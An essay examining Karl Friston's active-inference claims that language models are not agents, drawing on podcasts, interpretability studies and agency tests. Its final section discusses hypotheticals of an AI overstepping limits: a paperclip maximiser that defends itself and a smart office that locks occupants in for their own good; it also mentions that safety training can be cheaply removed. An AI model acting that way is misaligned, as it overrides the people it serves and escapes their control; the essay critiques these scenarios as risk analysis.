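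The wiring is too permissive as a test for agency. An ordinary thermostat seems to pass, because the switch that turns on the heating affects the thermostat's inside only through the room's temperature. To exclude it, the test must also require that the system represent actions it hasn't taken, and that requirement then mostly determines which systems count as agents.

Even people close to the theory disagree about what the mathematics establishes. Jeff Beck, a neuroscientist who works on active inference, later appeared in the Machine Learning Street Talk episode *VAEs Are Energy-Based Models?* (2026). By the episode's description, he argued that an agent and a rock have the same mathematical structure, since both turn inputs into outputs according to some policy. If he is right, an agent and a rock must differ in how complicated the policy is or how the system computes it, and a large AI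 system is very different from a rock in both respects.

Jan Kulveit applied active inference to language models in a December 2023 paper, which he discussed in AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024). He and his co-authors called the models atypical active inference agents. In their view, the models lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects, and they expected engineers to close it. On this account, a model's agency depended on how people deployed it, and could change without any change in the theory.

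### September 2025: can intelligence get too large?

Scarfe and Duggar interviewed Friston for an hour and 21 minutes and released the interview on 10 September 2025 as *Karl Friston - Why Intelligence Can't Get Too Large*. The notes don't include a recording date. According to them, Friston suggested a "Goldilocks zone" for intelligence, which doesn't seem to exist at the scale of atoms or of planets and solar systems but thrives somewhere in between. The notes contain no verdict on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability, although the title sounds like one.

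The notes leave out what sets the upper limit. A likely reason appears in his monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019), in which very small things follow quantum mechanics and very big ones follow classical mechanics. Random fluctuations cancel out in big things. If a million parts jitter independently, their average jitters a thousand times less than any one of them. A planet's motion has almost no randomness left, so astronomers can calculate its orbit centuries ahead.

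This can't be the whole explanation, because Friston's derivation of expected free energy also assumes vanishingly small fluctuations. In his theory, low noise is therefore a feature of systems that plan as well as of planets. A planet lacks organised activity that would let it sense its surroundings and respond, which is roughly what he told Fridman about the sun, but an engineer could supply such activity.

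Another possible limit is the time that distant parts need to coordinate. A nerve impulse travelling at 100 metres per second takes about 1.5 milliseconds to cross a brain. Light in an optical fibre crosses a data centre one kilometre wide in about 5 microseconds, so the data centre is about 300 times smaller than the brain when measured by signal delay. A signal can get halfway round the Earth by fibre in about a tenth of a second. Delay would cripple a mind the size of the solar system, since light takes around eight hours to cross the orbit of Neptune.

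So even if Friston is right about planets, this implies very little about superintelligence. A machine could be far more capable than any person and still fit inside a building. The limit would matter only to someone who expected intelligence to keep growing with physical size indefinitely.

On Singularity University's podcast, Friston said that measuring progress by the amount of data and the number of parameters was "exactly the wrong direction", and that one should look for the least data. His theory favours economical models because free energy penalises complexity, but the penalty is on how far beliefs move from their starting point, not on the number of parameters. It also doesn't imply that large models will stop improving. In January 2026 the show's host, who is sceptical that these systems understand anything, said that language models were winning mathematics olympiads and had apparently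 solved an open problem. AI systems have since solved much harder open problems. Friston may still be right that they use far more data than they should need.

His own plans for AI also allow for superintelligence. *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles* describes a series of stages ending in "shared (or super) intelligence", which emerges when many people and machines coordinate. Friston and his co-authors object to picturing superintelligence as a single giant mind, but not to one spread across many smaller minds. A Goldilocks zone for individual minds wouldn't limit how many of them could work together.

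## Interviews on language models: why Friston says they are not agents

Friston's fullest account of what language models lack comes from a podcast about military strategy. In No Way Out's *Karl Friston Decodes the Real OODA Loop*, he talks to Brian Rivera and Mark McGrath, who study the American air force colonel John Boyd and his "OODA loop" (observe, orient, decide, act). The episode is undated but is probably from spring 2026, since Friston mentions the Iran war and the Easter holidays. The three spend most of two hours matching Boyd's drawing of the loop to active inference and discuss AI only in the last few minutes.

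Friston began that part with the warning "don't take anything I say too seriously". He said he was not an influencer and took a strictly academic, and partly clinical, view. He explained why he thought large language models would reach a limit, but also called them probably the century's most impressive engineering feat "apart from going to the moon".

Friston argues that language models don't encode uncertainty, so they can't represent the limits of their knowledge. This means they can't estimate how much information an action would provide or how risky it would be. He concludes that they can't act intelligently and can only generate content. He called the hype about "agentic AI" built on language models (systems that use tools and work through tasks by themselves) "a nonsense", because "there's nothing on the inside".

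The last step of Friston's argument, as he put it, goes too far, because a system can act without acting intelligently. He had just spent two hours discussing that difference, and had told Rivera that 99% of human movement is quick and reflexive and needs no planning. A thermostat also acts without planning. He presumably means the narrower claim, more worth testing, that language models can't act as agents, choosing among actions by their expected consequences.

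### Do language models know what they don't know?

Taken literally, the first premise is false. A language model gives a probability to every possible next word, or piece of a word, and its basic training penalises false certainty. Suppose a model learns from written records of the two-box game, in which the arrow is right 80% of the time, and its penalty for each word is the surprise. If it assigns 80% probability to the side the arrow points to, its average penalty is 0.50 nats. If it assigns 99%, the average rises to 0.93. Training therefore pushes the model towards 80%.

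Friston could reply that these are probabilities of words. A model may split its probability between "car" and "automobile" without being uncertain about what is parked outside. But in the two-box records, the uncertainty about the word comes from uncertainty about the prize, and the model can't get the word probabilities right without somehow tracking the uncertainty about the prize. Experiments are needed to show whether models do this for facts in general.

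In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied the internal workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked which sport Michael Batkin, an invented person, plays, the model declined to answer. They traced this to a circuit that makes the model decline by default, unless other features switch the circuit off because a name is familiar. When they artificially switched on the "known answer" features, the model answered that Batkin plays chess. So this model has an internal signal for whether it knows something, though the signal can be wrong, for instance when the model recognises a name but doesn't know the fact in question.

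How much models use such signals varies widely. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, takes the questions a model fails to answer correctly and measures how often it gives a wrong answer instead of admitting that it doesn't know. Some leading models give wrong answers to most of these questions, and others do so far less often.

Friston's premise would be easier to believe if every model guessed most of the time, but even a high rate of guessing doesn't show that uncertainty is missing. In an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, a student who is only 20% sure should still guess, and a model trained under similar rules may learn to do the same. A low rate doesn't prove self-knowledge either, since a model that declined every question would score 0%. Convincing evidence would be a model that answers the questions it can get right and declines the rest, as Claude 3.5 Haiku did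 with the two kinds of name.

In *Predictive Minds*, Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov (2023) explain hallucination, when a model presents false information as fact, in almost the opposite way from Friston. They ask you to imagine that hearing is your only sense, and that every few minutes what you overhear jumps to a conversation from another year. You hear somebody draw a sword and shout that heretics must die. It could be history, a fantasy novel or a video game, and you have to keep all of these in mind to predict the next sentence. On their account, a language model has plenty of uncertainty but lacks a fixed place in the world from which it could work out which possibility is real.

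### Information gain and risk

The next premise is that language models can't evaluate information gain or risk. The model trained on the two-box records already has the probabilities needed to calculate information gain. It would put the odds for the prize's location at 80–20 after a look at the arrow and 50–50 after a look at the wall, and the difference in uncertainty is the 0.19 nats from the Mindscape section. But it may never calculate this difference or act on it. The premise is therefore about how a model uses its probabilities, and it can't be justified by saying that the model has no uncertainty.

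Friston defines risk in an unusual way, by rearranging expected free energy. Risk is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes an agent expects from an action and the outcomes it prefers:

$$\text{risk}(\pi) = D_{KL}\big[q(o\mid\pi)\,\|\,p_C(o)\big]$$

The other part of the score, ambiguity, is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the true state of the world. Friston's example was a portfolio manager who thinks of themselves as someone who earns a good return and doesn't lose money. McGrath thought this was much better than the usual definition of risk as volatility.

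It has a strange consequence, however. Suppose the manager's preferences give 90% to a gain and 10% to a loss, and the result will be plain to see, so ambiguity is zero. An investment with an 80% chance of a gain has a risk of 0.04. A guaranteed gain has a risk of 0.11, because certainty also differs from 90–10. The manager would choose the investment that loses money one time in five. With preferences of 99–1, the guaranteed gain has a risk of 0.01 and the other investment 0.43, so Friston can avoid the problem by making the preferences strong enough. Still, a machine could weigh risks sensibly without calculating this quantity, so failing to calculate it wouldn't show that the machine can't act intelligently.

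### Moving, selecting and prompting

In two earlier interviews, Friston put more weight on action itself. On StarTalk's *The Simulation Within with Karl Friston* (18 October 2024), the host, astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, asked who cares how a language model produces its answers if you can't tell the difference. Tyson was tired of hearing how special humans are and brought up the waggle dance of bees and the mounds of termites. Friston replied that a bee, a termite and a policeman bursting into a room all move, "whereas the large language model doesn't".

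Movement matters to Friston because a creature that moves must choose its data. A two-year-old learns what a ball is by looking at it from different places and playing with it, and can then recognise one anywhere. Language models are "just given everything", so they don't have to build a model of the world that works in new situations. Friston did grant that their attention heads, which weight earlier words by how much they matter for the next one, are selective because they ignore most of the text. He called producing the answer "the easy bit" and thought the intelligence lay in asking questions.

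But Friston had told Fridman that speaking is a way of moving. Kulveit and colleagues make the same point in Friston's vocabulary, describing a language model's outputs as the active states of its Markov blanket, so that each word is a very small action. These outputs change the world when people publish them, carry out the plans in them, feed them to other software or pick up an idea from them.

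In VERSES AI's *Karl's Corner*, an interview from August 2025, Friston contrasted this sort of output with "authentic agency". An agent uses a forward model (the model of consequences he had told Fridman about) to select among paths into the future. Language models, he said, can predict what comes next but don't control it. To be an agent, a language model would have to choose whom to listen to and, strictly speaking, issue the prompts itself.

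AI agents now do this, at least outwardly. An agent looking for a bug in a program decides which file to open, runs a test and reads the result, and it may write prompts for other models. Friston would presumably say that their reason for doing it matters. A timer that sends a chatbot the same question every morning also issues prompts, and nobody would call it an agent. The condition therefore has to be that the system asks because it expects to gain information from the answer.

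Friston's examples don't settle how much planning intelligence requires. On StarTalk, he said that a bee has experiences, makes plans and behaves intelligently, and that a language model that isn't an agent can't be intelligent. On No Way Out, he said that an insect simply reacts and has no choice about it. If that is right, a bee isn't an agent and, by his own rule, isn't intelligent.

### Kulveit's open loop

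Kulveit and colleagues thought that language models instead lacked a tight loop between acting and perceiving the effects. You see your hand as soon as you move it. In 2023, by contrast, a language model's answers might change something in the world, and that change might appear in the training data of a later model about a year afterwards.

They expected developers to close the feedback loop in three ways, each tighter than the last. Text from one model could end up in the next model's training data, companies could train on users' conversations, or a model could learn continuously from the responses it gets. They predicted that models would then become more agent-like and self-aware. Kulveit illustrated this on AXRP with a person who sees a building only through hundreds of security cameras and can find out most quickly which figure is them by waving.

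The interviewer, Daniel Filan, objected that a language model takes each word it produces as input before producing the next, so the loop already seems closed. Kulveit agreed that it sort of is while the model is running, but compared this to a short-term memory that is never stored. Most of what a model learns comes from training on text it had no part in producing. He guessed that this makes it hard for a model to learn what its own actions cause.

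Kulveit also conceded that a model trained only to predict text has nothing like the fixed preferences that evolution gave animals. Later training adds something similar by making the model expect to produce what a helpful assistant would. Filan pointed out that anyone could undo the safety part of that training in a large model for under a hundred dollars, which suggests that the model's goals are not deep-seated. The lack of fixed preferences seems a better objection to calling language models agents than the one about uncertainty, because an agent in Friston's theory needs preferences to choose.

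By late 2026, the loop between action and perception is closed within a task, since an agent that runs a program and reads the error message perceives the effect of its action. Reinforcement learning on such tasks also lets the results change the model's connections during training. Kulveit and colleagues counted this as only a minimal version of the loop, because what a model does after its release still doesn't feed back to it. They still expected models to become more agent-like as the loop tightened, without the new kind of machine that Friston thinks necessary.

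### Long tasks and the inside of the model

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of tasks that a model can complete half the time, based on how long they would take a skilled human. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (March 2025), METR put this time horizon at about an hour for the best model then available. The best models now have a time horizon of many hours. The tasks are largely software, where mistakes show up quickly, so the figure may not carry over to running a household. But the claim that language models "can only generate content" is wrong if it means that they can't complete long tasks.

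Friston can reasonably reply that competent behaviour doesn't show that a system has a model of consequences. On No Way Out, he described how athletes first think through a movement and then, after enough repetitions, do it by reflex. Language models learn from vast amounts of text by people who planned, and from extensive practice on tasks. They may have learned the habits without learning to plan, much as a device with a built-in reflex could turn towards the arrow on the wall.

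Success at such long tasks makes this harder to believe, because unexpected things happen during them and a habit only works in situations it fits. It is still possible, so it helps to look inside a model. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began the second line, and the line it wrote ended in "rabbit". When the team suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the line ended in "habit". When they activated a feature for "green", the model wrote a line that led up to "green".

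This experiment is evidence against Friston's claim that what comes next isn't under a language model's control. The model represented possible endings and built the line to reach one of them. But the case is narrow, because the ending was a word the model itself would write, whereas an agent in the world has to predict how other things will respond. The experiment also doesn't show that the model compared the endings by how good the results would be.

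Two tests would help show whether a language model plans or acts from habit. Researchers could change the rules of a task, such as by swapping the effects of two commands, and tell the model before it has tried either. A model that plans should change its choice at once, while one acting from habit should keep making the same choice until it fails. Researchers could also look inside the model for predictions about an action it rejected, alter those predictions, and see whether it now takes the action.

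The other test uses the two-box game with several independent arrows and lets the model give up a little reward to see a third arrow. If the first two disagree, the third raises its chance of finding the prize from 50% to 80%, so any planner should accept. If the first two agree, the model would choose the same box whichever way the third pointed, so an ordinary planner should refuse. Friston's curious agent would still give up to about 0.05 nats of reward just to be more certain.

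If a language model paid in the first case and refused in the second, in games unlike any it had practised, it would be choosing by consequences rather than out of curiosity alone. It would then be hard to deny that it was an agent by the definition Friston gave in *Karl's Corner*.

### Friston's forecast and his job at VERSES

At the end of No Way Out, Friston predicted that the future of AI lies with different technology. Some of it would imitate biology, and he listed computing with light, memristors (components whose resistance depends on their past), silver nanowires and organoids (small lumps of living brain tissue). Another approach is thermodynamic computing. He wanted machines with "constrained curiosity", which would represent their uncertainty and evaluate risk. A language model would then start prompting you because it wanted to know about you. It might develop a sense of self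 by learning about others, as he had described to Fridman, and it "might become conscious".

Besides agency, Friston gave efficiency and explainability as reasons for expecting a change. On StarTalk he said that brains run on 20 watts and that AI should be "the size of a bee". In *How Free Energy Shapes the Future of AI*, an undated episode of Singularity's Feedback Loop podcast, he also gave a physical argument for small data, that changing your mind literally takes energy. It does, but the minimum is tiny. Moving from 50–50 to 80–20 about the prize takes at least roughly 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature, so 20 watts could power about 20,000 billion billion such changes every second. Brains do seem to be far more energy-efficient than data centres, but this limit doesn't explain why, since both use far more energy than the minimum.

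Explainability is the weaker of the two reasons. Friston said that natural intelligence is always explainable, yet he had told Tyson that the beliefs in his theory are ones "you wouldn't be able to articulate". Researchers can at least look inside a language model and change one feature at a time, which is much harder to do with a person.

Friston also had a commercial interest in the alternative. He was chief scientist at VERSES, which sold Genius, a product based on his approach that the company described as "an agentic enterprise intelligence platform". TipRanks' *VERSES AI renews agreement with chief scientist Karl Friston* reported that his contract was exclusive and that its extension included performance-based incentives. VERSES was still running his monthly interview in March 2026, so he probably held the job when he called agentic AI nonsense.

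He no longer has that role. On 18 June 2026, VERSES AI (2026) announced that it had accepted his resignation and would stop all its AI research and development. The company had spent four months trying to raise money, merge or sell assets, and it cited its limited capital and the time it would need to bring in revenue. It gave no reason for his departure. The company's lack of money doesn't show that Friston's theory is wrong, but it has stopped building his alternative, while the language models he expected to reach a limit have kept improving.

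### Paperclips and locked offices

Friston said more about AI risk on Feedback Loop than in the other three interviews. He and the host, Steven Parton, discussed the paperclip scenario, a thought experiment in which a very capable AI whose goal is to make paperclips turns everything into them. Friston thought the free energy principle rules this out, because the principle is about sustainability, and a system that lasts must stay within limits.

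That doesn't follow, because the principle is supposed to describe anything that persists, and a paperclip factory that defended itself and secured its own supplies could persist for a very long time. It would stay within its own limits, but the theory doesn't require those limits to suit us. An engineer who wrote a preference for paperclips into a generative model would get an agent that acts to make paperclips.

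When Parton pushed back, Friston agreed that one could imagine things going wrong, such as a smart office that decides conditions outside are bad and locks everyone in for their own good. But he couldn't really see it happening, because nobody would buy such a building, and he regards the market as a form of natural selection. Market selection works for faults that customers notice in time to avoid. But the people in the office would discover the fault only after the doors had locked, and if an AI system were powerful enough, customers might not get another chance to choose a different one.

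He took the danger of too much connection more seriously. In his theory, individuals exist because their Markov blankets keep them partly separate from everything else, and he worried that letting everyone communicate with everyone would wear that separation away. On StarTalk he called the "large" in large language models "seductive" and "very dangerous", though he was talking about energy use and sustainability. He also said that someone could use his theory to build a terminator, but that it wouldn't strictly comply with the free energy principle. The discussion of AI on No Way Out didn't cover safety or regulation.
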